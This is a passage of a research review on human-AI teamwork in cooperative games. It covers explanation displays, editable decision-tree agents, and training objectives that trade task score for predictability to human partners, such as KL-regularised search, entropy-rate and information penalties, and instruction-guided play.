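Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. Half the participants also saw the agent's guess about what they were doing, and the experts among them were slower than experts who saw only how the agent chose its own actions.

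Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already understood the agent well enough, so reading the display took them more time than it saved. The measured times fit this explanation, but participants' workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the displays.

Unlike the building times, the ratings were similar for novices and experts, so the researchers analysed the two groups together. Participants felt closer to the agent when they saw the tree than when they had no explanation. They also considered it more intelligent and gave it higher marks for its qualities as a teammate and for how well they worked together. The agent followed the same policy every time, but the researchers told participants that they were playing with three different agents and corrected this only at the end.

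This is good evidence that an explanation can raise ratings without improving the agent's play, though the individual results are fragile. The researchers used ten rating scales, and only the difference in closeness would remain significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. Participants also knew that the study was about explanations and watched a short video about each display, which may have encouraged them to value the more elaborate displays.

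### Trees that players could edit

The Minecraft agent was rule-based, but readable agents can also be trained. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train decision trees to play Overcooked, and let some players rewrite the trees.

They did this because existing agents couldn't adopt a human's strategy. In one test game, the human put an onion on the counter for an agent published by Carroll and colleagues to pick up. The agent stood still for about 80 per cent of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. In another game, the human used the agent's own strategy, with each cook carrying their own ingredients around the kitchen, and the team scored 40.

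The trees started with 256 leaves, or possible endings, because large trees were easier to train. The researchers then removed every branch the agent could never reach. For example, after one question has shown that the pot is full, a later question about whether it is full has only one possible answer. This left two leaves in the tree for one kitchen and three in the tree for the other, without changing what the agent did.

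Each leaf of the tree contains probabilities for actions such as fetching an onion or serving soup, so even a player who understands the rule can't always predict the next action. The researchers penalised this uncertainty in training but didn't eliminate it, because trees without randomness performed worse.

The 50 participants formed five groups of ten. Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, a new kitchen in which soups with mixed ingredients were worth more. The groups differed in what happened between rounds:

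- The *editing* group could change the tree's questions, actions and probabilities, with no time limit.
- The *retraining* group saw a tree that the program had tried to improve by training for five minutes with a model of the player.
- The *viewing* group saw a tree that never changed.
- The *hidden-tree* group played with that same tree without seeing it.
- The *network* group played with an opaque neural network trained by fictitious co-play.

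The trees were weaker from the start, averaging 315 points with their training partners in Forced Coordination and 171 in Optional Collaboration, compared with 403 and 295 for the networks. These scores include small rewards for steps such as filling a pot. In Forced Coordination, the network group's best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups. In Optional Collaboration, the network group beat the retraining, viewing and hidden-tree groups, but its lead over the editing group wasn't significant.

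Players who could edit the tree did better in the Optional Collaboration kitchen than those who could only look at it. Seeing the tree made no detectable improvement compared with having it hidden. Only the editing and retraining groups improved their scores significantly over the four rounds, and they did so only in that kitchen.

Readable policies therefore lost mainly because the researchers couldn't train a tree to play as well as a network. The hidden tree had the same handicap, so having to read the tree can't explain the loss. In Optional Collaboration, a pair of simple hand-written programs scored 408 points by sharing ingredients. No group came close to that score, so neither readability nor neural networks had solved teamwork there.

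In the same kitchen, the editing and network groups both viewed their partners more positively than the retraining and hidden-tree groups did. The editing group also rated its partner as more fluent to work with than those two groups did, and the network group trusted its partner more than they did. The editing and network groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. In Forced Coordination, no ratings differed significantly between the groups, even though the network group scored higher.

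With ten people per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so these null results don't show that the partners were equally popular. The benefits of editing also depended on the person. Participants rated the editor's usability at 58 on average, but some scores were above 75 and others below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Most participants came from engineering, so a broader group might have found the trees harder to use.

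### Knowing what, knowing why and having chosen

These experiments combine three possible reasons for liking a partner: the person knows what it will do, knows why it does it, or has chosen its behaviour. The table shows which of these differed in the main comparisons, and whether the agent's policy or settings also differed.

| Comparison | Knowing what | Knowing why | Having chosen | Agent's behaviour |
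|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Shaping: fixed or hidden | Differs | Differs somewhat | Same | Different random settings |
| Behavior Shaping: controllable or fixed | About the same | About the same | Differs | Different settings |
| Minecraft: tree or no explanation | Differs | Differs | Same | Same policy |
| Overcooked: viewing or hidden tree | Differs | Differs | Same | Same policy |
| Overcooked: editing or viewing | May differ | May differ | Differs | Different policies |

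*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* best isolates the effect of knowing what an agent will do from that of knowing why. A separate network learned from an agent's past games to predict its next few actions, and the game displayed these predictions as a trail of arrows and icons. The agent itself remained a black box. Teams scored higher with the predictions, and players were more aware of what was going on. The display didn't include the agent's reasons, although a player who saw the arrows leading to a pot could often guess the goal.

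None of these designs isolates the effect of knowing why an agent acted as it did. The decision trees gave reasons, but in Minecraft they also helped people predict the agent's next action. Explaining only finished moves, after the game, would come closer to isolating that effect, provided that players didn't meet the same agent again and use the reasons to predict what it would do.

The comparison between the controllable and fixed partners is the most useful for judging the effect of having chosen a partner's settings. After McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for how well each partner seemed to follow its settings, the two partners' predictability ratings differed by only 0.01 steps. People still rated the controllable partner 0.94 steps higher for effectiveness and 0.83 higher for enjoyment, so greater predictability can't explain those differences.

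The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting a suitable partner. Someone who likes serving can set the controllable agent to load onions, while a fixed agent may also try to serve. The regression adjusts for the settings' average effects, but not for how well they suit a particular person. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask players which settings they want, then give some players those settings but tell them the computer picked at random.

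The same problem is worse when people edit a tree. The editing group chose its partner's behaviour but also ended up with a higher-scoring partner, and either the choice or the higher score could have raised the ratings.

### Partners that abandon what they announced

Information about a partner can also lower people's ratings of it if its behaviour doesn't match. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked with a learned agent that announced its current task, such as fetching an onion. Some participants heard the announcements, some read them on screen, and the rest received none.

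Teams with announcements averaged 114 points and those without averaged 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it at 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for those who read the messages and 4.65 for those with a silent agent. The low rating for speech remained statistically significant after a correction for all 13 scales.

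The agent chose its task again at every time step, so an accurate announcement could be out of date a moment later. One participant who read the messages complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". Fernandes and Sardinha think that speech made people expect a committed partner, which this agent couldn't be. The synthetic voice may also have annoyed people. Several participants in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, which could explain why their ratings suffered less.

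Both messages described the agent's current task, but only the one in Minecraft reliably showed what the agent would do for the next few seconds, because that agent finished each action before choosing another. This may be one reason the Minecraft message helped novices.

People also value obedience in teammates they command. In *F.A.C.U.L.* (2025), 24 regular players of a commercial shooting game compared several ways of playing, including with a companion that understood spoken or written language and with teammates they controlled through a command wheel. They particularly favoured the language-based companion for its teamwork and accuracy in carrying out commands. Control alone can't explain this preference, because both options offered it. However, the researchers had selected players who already knew the companion, which may have influenced the result.

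McDonald and Gonzalez found that people judged a partner more harshly for ignoring its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves. When a partner seemed to follow its settings five steps less closely, its effectiveness rating fell by about 2.8 steps if it was fixed and about 3.7 steps if it was controllable. According to their model, the controllable partner lost all of its advantage in effectiveness and enjoyment once it seemed to follow its settings about five steps less closely than average.

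## Training objectives that trade task reward for predictability

Designers can also build predictability into an agent during training, by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it departs from what its partner expects. The general form is

$$J(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected team score of policy $\pi$, $D(\pi)$ measures the departure, and $\lambda$ is its price in points. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. The methods differ mainly in what they use for $D$. (Off-belief learning has a similar aim but no penalty, and Behavior Shaping adds weights to the reward for particular tasks, not for predictability.)

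If a policy already has the highest possible $J$, a penalty can only lower its score with the training partner or leave it unchanged. But a person may misread a move that the training partner handles perfectly, so a policy with a lower $J$ can still earn more points with people.

### Staying close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues at Meta and MIT measure the departure from recorded human play. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), they first train a network to predict what a person would do, which gives each move $a$ a human frequency $\tau(a)$. If $Q(a)$ is the move's estimated value, they look for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

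$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent plays exactly like the human model. The solution is a *human-regularised policy*:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose move A has a value of 1.0 and people choose it 10 per cent of the time, while move B has a value of 0.8 and people choose it 90 per cent of the time. The odds of B over A are then $9 \times e^{-0.2/\lambda}$. The table shows the result for three values of $\lambda$. The fourth column is for a partner who misreads A half the time, which lowers A's average value to 0.7.

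| $\lambda$ | Chance of B | Expected value | Expected value if the partner often misreads A | Partner's average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.97 | 0.71 | 2.9 bits |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.6 bits |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.6 bits |

A higher $\lambda$ makes the agent less surprising. It lowers the score if the partner understands both moves, but raises it if the partner often misreads A. The score stays the same when A's average value is 0.8, because the two moves are then equally good.

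An intermediate $\lambda$ also makes the agent more random. At 0.1, it chooses between A and B almost evenly, so even a partner who knows the policy can't reliably predict which it will choose. A greedy version avoids this by always picking the move with the highest $Q(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a)$. In the example, it plays A if $\lambda$ is below 0.091 and B if it is above.

### How much human-likeness costs in Hanabi

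Jacob and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi with about 240,000 two-player games from an online platform. Their search program simulates games from each legal move to estimate the points that follow. The table shows how often the program's top-ranked move matched the one a person had made, and the average score when two copies of the greedy version played together. The values of $\lambda$ are larger than in the example because Hanabi scores go up to 25.

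| Agent | Human moves matched | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Search only ($\lambda = 0$) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | About the same as imitation | 21.98 |
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 19.72 |

Adding a little search to imitation raises the score by more than two points without making the agent less human-like. The imitation network has learned people's mistakes along with their conventions, and search removes the worst mistakes, such as losing the last life. Lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.5 raises the score by another 1.7 points but reduces the match with human moves by about eight percentage points. With no penalty, both the score and the match get worse.

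Setting $\lambda = 0$ lowers the score, even though it removes a constraint, because each copy's search assumes that the other will follow the imitation policy. Without the penalty, both copies abandon that policy, so both are wrong about their partner. When only one player searches and the other follows the imitation policy, removing the penalty lowers the score much less, from 23.07 to 22.78. The penalty therefore helps largely by keeping each player close to what the other expects.

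An imitation agent that copied the variation in human play, choosing moves at random in proportion to how often humans made them, averaged 8.81 points when paired with a copy of itself. Always choosing the most common human move raised the average to 19.72. Being consistent did not hurt the agent because a cooperative game has no opponent to exploit a fixed habit.

Jacob and colleagues found the same improvement without a trade-off in chess and Go. Adding light search to imitation predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone and also played much better, perhaps because strong human players plan ahead too. But none of these results involved a live human partner, and matching recorded moves is only a proxy for matching what a particular person expects.

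### Testing human-regularised agents with people

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports a test with people. It starts from a common method in which an agent learns the best way to play with a fixed imitation network. An agent trained this way averaged 23.19 points with the network, while two copies of the network scored only 19.72 together. The researchers suspect that the agent exploits the network's flaws, perhaps by finding strange moves that happen to prompt better replies from the network but would confuse a person.

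Their alternative, piKL3, has three steps:

1. They ran human-regularised search with $\lambda$ varying around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained a new human model on the 250,000 games this produced. A lower $\lambda$ gives stronger play, so the new model covers a range of skill levels.
2. They trained an agent to play well with that model, with a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) for moves that people rarely make.
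3. During actual games, the agent searches again before each move, but stays close to the policy from the second step unless it finds a serious mistake.

The penalty in the second step mostly affects choices between moves of nearly equal value. To beat a move that people make 90 per cent of the time, a move that they make 1 per cent of the time must be worth at least $0.1 \times \log 90 = 0.45$ points more. The final search guards against bad choices by the network. Real people create situations that never came up in training, where those choices can be arbitrarily bad, and simulating a few moves is often enough to reveal a disaster.

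In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability played with piKL3, an ordinary agent trained without the penalty, and a human expert, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.18 points with piKL3, 16.73 with the ordinary agent and 14.54 with the experts. The standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the two agents' scores are indistinguishable and even their lead over the experts is uncertain. The 14 participants who considered themselves experts averaged 23.14 points with a human expert, 19.29 with piKL3 and 16.93 with the ordinary agent. A model of the average online player evidently doesn't capture the conventions that experts share.

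The second experiment focused on experts, who alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got perfect scores in 32 per cent of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23 per cent with the ordinary agent. The reported $p$-values are 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Judging by the standard errors, these come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. The results favour piKL3, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

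Even a clear lead wouldn't show that the penalty was responsible, because piKL3 also had a better human model and searched during play. The researchers couldn't run enough games to test each part separately. Their results also cover only scores, not which agent the experts preferred. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and had played repeatedly with both, so a few questions at the end would have shown whether they preferred the more human-like one.

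A much simpler agent, Cyclone, stays close to human play without an explicit penalty for departing from it. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes how its designer, Nicholas Kantack, gave it twelve factors that Hanabi players consider, such as the value of playing a playable card or of discarding one that a hint has singled out. The agent multiplies each factor by a weight and picks the move with the highest total. Kantack first adjusted the weights to reproduce 376 of his own decisions, and the best version matched 64.2 per cent of them. He then trained another version to score well when playing with this clone of himself.

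The second version could depart from human play, but with only twelve weights it had few ways to develop a private code. In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people who had never played with the agents played two games with each of seven agents. Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, four more than an off-belief agent. A model of one person was apparently enough to prepare it for 21 others. The contest measured scores, so it doesn't show whether people liked playing with Cyclone.

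### Penalising uncertainty about what comes next

A designer without human data can penalise unpredictability itself. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, use the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next situation for an observer who knows the current one. If $X_t$ is the situation at step $t$, the training objective is

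$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] - k\bar h, \qquad \bar h = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(X_t \mid X_{t-1}).$$

$R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $k$ sets the price of uncertainty.

The entropy rate excludes variety that follows a rule, unlike action entropy in the 2025 Hanabi study. A cook that always walks from the onions to the pot and back has an entropy rate of zero, because anyone who sees where it is knows where it will go next.

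To estimate the uncertainty, a second network learns to predict the next situation from the current situation and the agent's action. The agent receives a larger penalty when these predictions tend to be wrong. Because the network receives the action as an input, its errors don't include the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose. If the world has no randomness, the estimated penalty is zero for every policy, including one that chooses actions at random.

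Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this shortcut is safe in one important case. At least one policy that never randomises achieves the lowest estimated penalty, and any non-randomising policy that does so also has the lowest true entropy rate. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that randomise, or to the best compromise between reward and uncertainty.

In Overcooked, the shortcut could discourage an agent from coordinating with its human partner when it should. The game's rules involve no chance, so the partner would be the main source of prediction errors. The agent might reduce its penalty by working where the partner's moves matter least.

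The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and simulated traffic. On a motorway, their agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. Adding the penalty with $k = 0.5$ lowered the average speed from 5.62 to 5.06 and the reward per step from about 0.77 to 0.71. But the episodes lasted longer, presumably because the agents crashed less often, so the total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0.

At a roundabout, however, agents with the penalty kept up a constant high speed to get through as quickly as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. Their movement was regular, but a driver waiting to enter might have preferred a car that slowed down. The experiments didn't test this because they included no human drivers.

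### Penalising the information an agent uses

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, put the price on information. Their agent doesn't act directly on what it observes. It first compresses each observation $s$ into a summary $z$, and also predicts the next summary from the current one and its action. Its adjusted reward is

$$r - \lambda\log\frac{\phi(z' \mid s')}{m(z' \mid z,a)},$$

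where $z'$ is the next summary, $\phi(z' \mid s')$ is its probability after the agent has seen the next observation, and $m(z' \mid z,a)$ is the probability the agent predicted beforehand. The agent pays only for what the observation adds to its prediction.

Suppose the summary records whether the road ahead is clear, and the agent is certain of the answer once it looks. If it had predicted a clear road with probability 0.5, finding one uses $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ bit. With a predicted probability of 0.9, it uses 0.15 bits. The agent can use fewer bits by predicting better or by choosing situations that are easier to predict.

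In simulated driving, agents with a tight limit on information overtook fewer cars and left a larger gap to the car in front. Overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are, and the agents used more information whenever another car came within 15 metres. On a simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation, an agent trained with the method earned a reward of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best earlier compression method.

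An agent that needs little information can also carry out much of its plan without looking. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if it uses at most $C$ units of information per episode, acting without any observations lowers its expected reward by at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward possible and one unit is about 1.44 bits. If $C$ is 0.02, the loss is at most 10 per cent of that maximum. Once $C$ reaches 2, the formula allows a loss of 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. At 0.3 bits per observation, an agent gets there after about ten observations, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

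Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that low-information agents will often earn less reward on the task they trained for, which they think is probably unavoidable. But in these experiments, the same agents did better than others when observations went missing, the robot became heavier or the floor became more slippery.

Working with an unfamiliar person is also a change from training, but it's doubtful that the benefit carries over, because adapting to a partner takes information. In the earlier example, a kitchen agent gives way only if its partner blocked it in the previous round, so it needs 1 bit of information to decide whether to give way or go first. If the penalty for using information were high enough, the agent would stop checking and always go first. It would then be easier to predict but worse to share a corridor with. Eysenbach and colleagues tested robots and driving programs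 without human partners, so their results can't show how people would rate agents that give up task reward for predictability.

### Fixing the convention with an instruction

Many conventions work equally well as long as both partners know which one applies, so choosing a familiar one should not reduce task reward. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) let a person choose the convention in ordinary language.

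A game called Say-Select illustrates the problem. Five balls lie on a table, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice can see the values but may only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. After he collects a ball's points, the ball goes back on the table with a value of −1.

The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball whose number Alice says, and to end the game when she repeats a number, since that ball is now worth −1. But as with colour codes in Hanabi, training on reward alone does not favour the natural meaning, because "1" would work just as well if it meant the third ball.

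Hu and Sadigh give a language model an instruction such as "Select the same number as Alice", along with a description of the current situation. The model then provides a probability $p(a)$ for each move, and the agent chooses the move with the highest

$$Q(a) + \lambda\log p(a).$$

This is the greedy human-regularised rule with the language model's probabilities in place of human frequencies. It therefore needs no record of human games.

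The reward is still necessary because the instruction doesn't cover everything. A language model with about 6 billion parameters couldn't determine when Bob should end the game, but the agent could learn that from the points. The instruction only has to steer training towards one of the many good solutions.

In Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh ask the language model whether each move fits the instruction, and score a yes as 1 and a no as 0. They multiply these scores by a factor $\beta$ and convert them into probabilities $p$, so $\log p$ is higher by $\beta$ for a move that fits than for one that doesn't. The agent will therefore break the instruction only for a move worth at least $\lambda\beta$ extra points. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.3, the agent follows the instruction when the choice hardly matters, but still breaks it to save a game.

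Different instructions produced Hanabi agents that were about equally strong but played differently, which suggests that following the instructions lowered their scores little, if at all. Hu and Sadigh also had people play with the agents, and report that people coordinated significantly better when they knew the agent's instruction. This benefit came from telling people about the convention, in addition to training the agent to follow it. People may not have enjoyed playing with the agents more, even though they performed better. In McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked experiment, players rated an agent as more predictable when they could see its settings but didn't clearly enjoy it more.

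Instructions work only if someone can describe the agent's moves in words, which is easy for "discard the oldest card" but hard for the joint angles of a robot arm. The instruction also stays fixed throughout training, so a player who wants a different convention needs a newly trained agent.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Once people have learned what an AI does well, retraining it can make that knowledge out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) studied this problem in teams in which an AI recommends an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The paper found that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less accurate, because the new version makes mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one.

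Their remedy is to make such mistakes more expensive in training. If $L$ is the ordinary penalty for the new model's errors, the new objective is to minimise

$$L + \lambda_c L_{\text{old correct}},$$

where $L_{\text{old correct}}$ counts only the errors on cases that the old model got right.

Suppose the old model is right in 80 cases out of 100. A user has learned which 80 these are and accepts the model's answers there. The user answers the other 20 alone and gets 14 right, so the team is right in 94 cases. The table compares two possible updates, assuming the user hasn't changed their habits yet.

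| | Old model | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still right on the 80 familiar cases | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Right on the other 20 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| AI's total | 80 | 88 | 85 |
| Team's total | 94 | 86 | 93 |

Update 1 produces the better AI, but the team gets eight fewer correct answers because the AI improves only in cases where the user ignores it. If every error counts equally, the training penalty is $12 + 8\lambda_c$ for Update 1 and $15 + \lambda_c$ for Update 2, so Update 2 has the lower penalty when $\lambda_c$ exceeds about 0.43.

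Predictability raises the team's result here only while the user keeps their old habits. If they learn where Update 1 is reliable, the team can do better with it. The user could accept its answers in the 20 unfamiliar cases and get 16 right instead of 14, and might learn to spot some of the eight new errors. How much task reward to give up for predictability therefore depends on how quickly people relearn and how much harm their mistakes do in the meantime.

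The experiment with people showed that incompatible updates can hurt a team. Bansal and colleagues tested the new training objective only on existing datasets, so no teammates rated the resulting models. The objective also doesn't transfer directly to a game like Hanabi, where there is no single correct move and one changed convention can affect every later move.

### Penalising moves that look irrational

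Siu and colleagues propose in their 2025 study that training should discourage moves that a human would consider irrational, as well as rewarding points. The simplest version is

$$r - cB,$$

where $B$ is 1 if the move looks irrational to the partner and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the price. They didn't train such an agent, so the support for the idea comes from how people reacted to existing ones.

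The most direct evidence comes from a button that people could click to flag questionable moves. The agent had played a card already known to be unplayable in 43 per cent of the clicks that followed a play, and had thrown away a card known to be playable in 13 per cent of those that followed a discard. Both blunders are rare overall, so people clearly noticed them. But most of the clicks after plays and discards were about other moves, which a penalty on these two blunders would not change.

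The study also estimates that teamwork ratings are nine points lower for each extra percentage point of moves that discard a playable card. That estimate excludes RandomBot, and none of the other agents made this mistake in more than about 0.5 per cent of its moves. Even if the discards cause the lower ratings, the predicted difference between the best and worst of these agents is only about 4.5 points.

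Siu and colleagues suggest that their correlations could help set the weights in a training reward, but an agent could exploit many such rewards. RandomBot, the partner people liked least, had the highest action entropy of the eight agents, so a large bonus for varied moves could push training towards similar play. RandomBot also had one of the lowest rates of playing cards that its own information showed to be unplayable, probably because it lost so early that it seldom had the chance. An agent penalised for such plays could in principle avoid the penalty by losing early too.

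Penalizing a dominated move doesn't lower task reward, because the agent had a better one, but penalizing a sound move that only looks bad can lower it. Siu and colleagues mention move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol. Observers first took the move for a mistake and later saw it as the turning point, and a penalty based on appearances would have discouraged it.

In a cooperative game, even a sound move can lose points if it makes the partner stop cooperating. Suppose an odd-looking discard gains a Hanabi team 0.3 points, but the partner might conclude that the agent is careless and ignore its later hints, which would lose the team 2 points. The discard is worth making only if the chance of that reaction is below 15 per cent. A first estimate of this chance could come from the button data, by checking whether players were less likely to act on the agent's next hint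 after clicking the button.

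## What predictability, interpretability and trust add across the studies

These training methods assume that people work better with, or prefer, a partner they can predict. Mayer and colleagues write in their introduction that people prefer non-adaptive, rule-based agents to learning ones because the rule-based agents are predictable and easy to work with. The experiments support this only indirectly, because none varied how consistently an agent acts while keeping its skill the same.

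### The comparisons side by side

In the table, "only inferred" means that the study did not measure predictability separately, so any claim about it rests on how the agents work.

| Study and task | Partners | People | Higher score | Higher rating | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 2021, Hanabi | Rule-based SmartBot, learned other-play agent | 29 | No difference detected | SmartBot | Measured, by a statement about reliability |
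| Siu and colleagues, 2025, Hanabi | Eight agents, rule-based and learned | 241 | Off-belief agents above other-play | Off-belief agents among the best | Measured, as part of the overall rating |
| Attig and colleagues, Hanabi | Human, rule-based Piers, learned Rainbow | 94 | Not reported | Human, then Piers | Measured |
| Yang and colleagues, Burrito-PO | PIP and two other learned agents | 66 | PIP | PIP | Measured |
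| Zhang and colleagues, Overcooked | CECP and five other learned agents | 73 | CECP | CECP, on adaptation and frustration | Measured, as consistency |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Overcooked | Adaptive agent and two other learned agents | 119 | Adaptive agent | Adaptive agent, compared with one of the two | Only inferred |
| *CooT*, Overcooked | Adaptive CooT and three other learned agents | 36 | CooT | CooT | Only inferred |
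| Mayer and colleagues, target interception | Five rule-based agents | 287 | Ignorant with few targets, Omit level with it or just ahead with many | Omit above Ignorant | Only inferred |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, table-carrying | Fixed, mutually adapting and human-following robots | 69 | Fixed robot, by design | Mutually adapting robot trusted slightly more than the fixed one | Varied together with the robot's goal |
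| McDonald and Gonzalez, Overcooked | One learned agent with hidden, visible or chosen settings | 116 | Ratings adjusted for score | Agent with chosen settings | Manipulated, by showing the settings |
| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft | One rule-based agent with different explanations | 30 | Depended on the player's experience | Agent with the full decision tree | Manipulated, by showing the rules |

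In two of these studies, the 2021 Hanabi experiment and the target game, people clearly turned down a partner that had earned about as many points as the one they preferred, or more. The target game had only rule-based agents, so the evidence that people prefer a rule-based partner to an equally successful learned one comes only from the Hanabi experiment, which tested 29 people with two programs.

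The 2025 Hanabi study found that score predicted ratings only weakly, even though participants earned a dollar for each point in their average score. But the study fits the Overcooked results better than this finding suggests, because the well-liked off-belief agents also scored higher with people than the other-play agent did. The other-play agent had done better than them in games with unfamiliar programs.

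The two studies that manipulated predictability most directly did so by changing what people knew about the agent. Reading an agent's settings can help someone predict it even if its behavior is no more consistent, so these studies can't show whether people want a more consistent partner.

### How predictability can work through the score

If people score more with a partner they can anticipate, part of the value of predictability is already in the team score. Let $p$ be the chance that the human anticipates the partner's move, $H$ the team's points when they do, and $L$ the points when they don't. The average is

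$$pH + (1-p)L.$$

Suppose a flexible partner brings 10 points when the human anticipates it and 2 when not. A rule-like partner brings only 8 and 2, but the human anticipates it 95 per cent of the time. The rule-like partner averages

$$0.95 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 2 = 7.7,$$

and the flexible one averages $2 + 8p$. The flexible partner therefore wins only if the human anticipates it more than about 71 per cent of the time, although it is never worse than the rule-like one in the same circumstances.

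That threshold depends on how many points are lost when the human misreads a partner. If both partners still earned 6 points when misread, the rule-like one would average 7.9, and the human would need to read the flexible one correctly only 47.5 per cent of the time for it to match that score. This may be one reason flexible learned agents do well in Overcooked, where mistakes are easier to repair than in Hanabi.

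The comparison also changes with practice. Suppose a person anticipates the flexible partner half the time in the first round, and each further round closes a fifth of the gap to 90 per cent. In round $n$, the chance is then

$$p_n = 0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}.$$

The flexible partner scores more than the rule-like one from the fifth round on, and its total passes the rule-like partner's in the tenth. It would therefore average 1.1 points a round less than the rule-like partner in an experiment with three rounds per partner, but more in one with 20.

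An analysis that adjusts for the score removes any effect predictability has through the score. McDonald and Gonzalez found that showing people an agent's settings had no clear effect on their enjoyment at a given score. Their estimate covers only what predictability adds beyond the score, so it doesn't show that predictability is of little use.

### What could remain when the scores are equal

If the human anticipates the flexible partner in 71.25 per cent of rounds, both partners average 7.7 points. But the flexible partner surprises the human about 29 times in 100 rounds, and the rule-like one five times. A person might mind this difference for several reasons, some better supported than others.

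Predictability can reduce the effort of working with a teammate. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied a form of chess in which two partners play one side. The "brain" names a type of piece and the "hand" chooses a move with it. The 21 participants, from a local chess club, picked their role on every turn and left the other to an AI teammate. One participant called the brain role "double thinking" because it meant choosing a piece and also working out what the teammate would do with it. The second step would take little thought if the teammate were easy to predict.

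When the target game had many targets, ratings of how easy an agent was to play with were also among the best predictors of which agent people chose. But people may call an agent easy because they like it. Direct questions about workload give less support to the idea that people prefer agents that are easier to play with. Participants in the 2021 Hanabi study were split on which agent was more work, and the explanations in Minecraft made no significant difference to reported workload.

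There is better evidence that people react strongly to apparent betrayals. In one study, chess players teamed up with Maia, a chess engine trained to predict human moves, which the researchers kept at the level of an intermediate club player throughout. One player began restricting Maia's options after an early move that "lost me my knight". Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose.

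The 2025 Hanabi ratings are consistent with this. An agent's teamwork rating was about 6.5 points lower for each extra percentage point of its moves that played a card it could tell was unplayable. (This excludes two rule-based agents, RandomBot and HolmesBot, which tend to lose too early to make this mistake often.) The rating was only about 0.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of plays the agent could tell were safe. Siu and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to bad events than to good ones. The slopes are rough because there were so few agents. The bad plays also lose the team a life, so showing that people mind the surprise itself would require surprising moves that don't hurt the team.

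People may also want to feel understood. In the target game, agreement with "The bot understood my intentions" helped predict which agent people chose, whether there were few targets or many. But how well an agent understands its human partner is separate from how easily the partner can predict it. A cook that always walks clockwise, for example, is easy to predict but doesn't respond to anyone. If feeling understood matters most, people could prefer a responsive partner that is harder to predict.

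### Interpretability as a guard against wrong explanations

Interpretability should matter most when a partner does something odd and the human has to guess why. The chess players could see only the teammate's choice of piece or move, so they had to guess its reasons. One wondered whether an unexpected choice had "some deeper reasoning I didn't think about". Another assumed for a while that the engine had a plan. These two gave the teammate the benefit of the doubt, but another player suspected it of playing badly on purpose. A correct explanation could have helped all of them, even if it didn't make the next move easier to predict.

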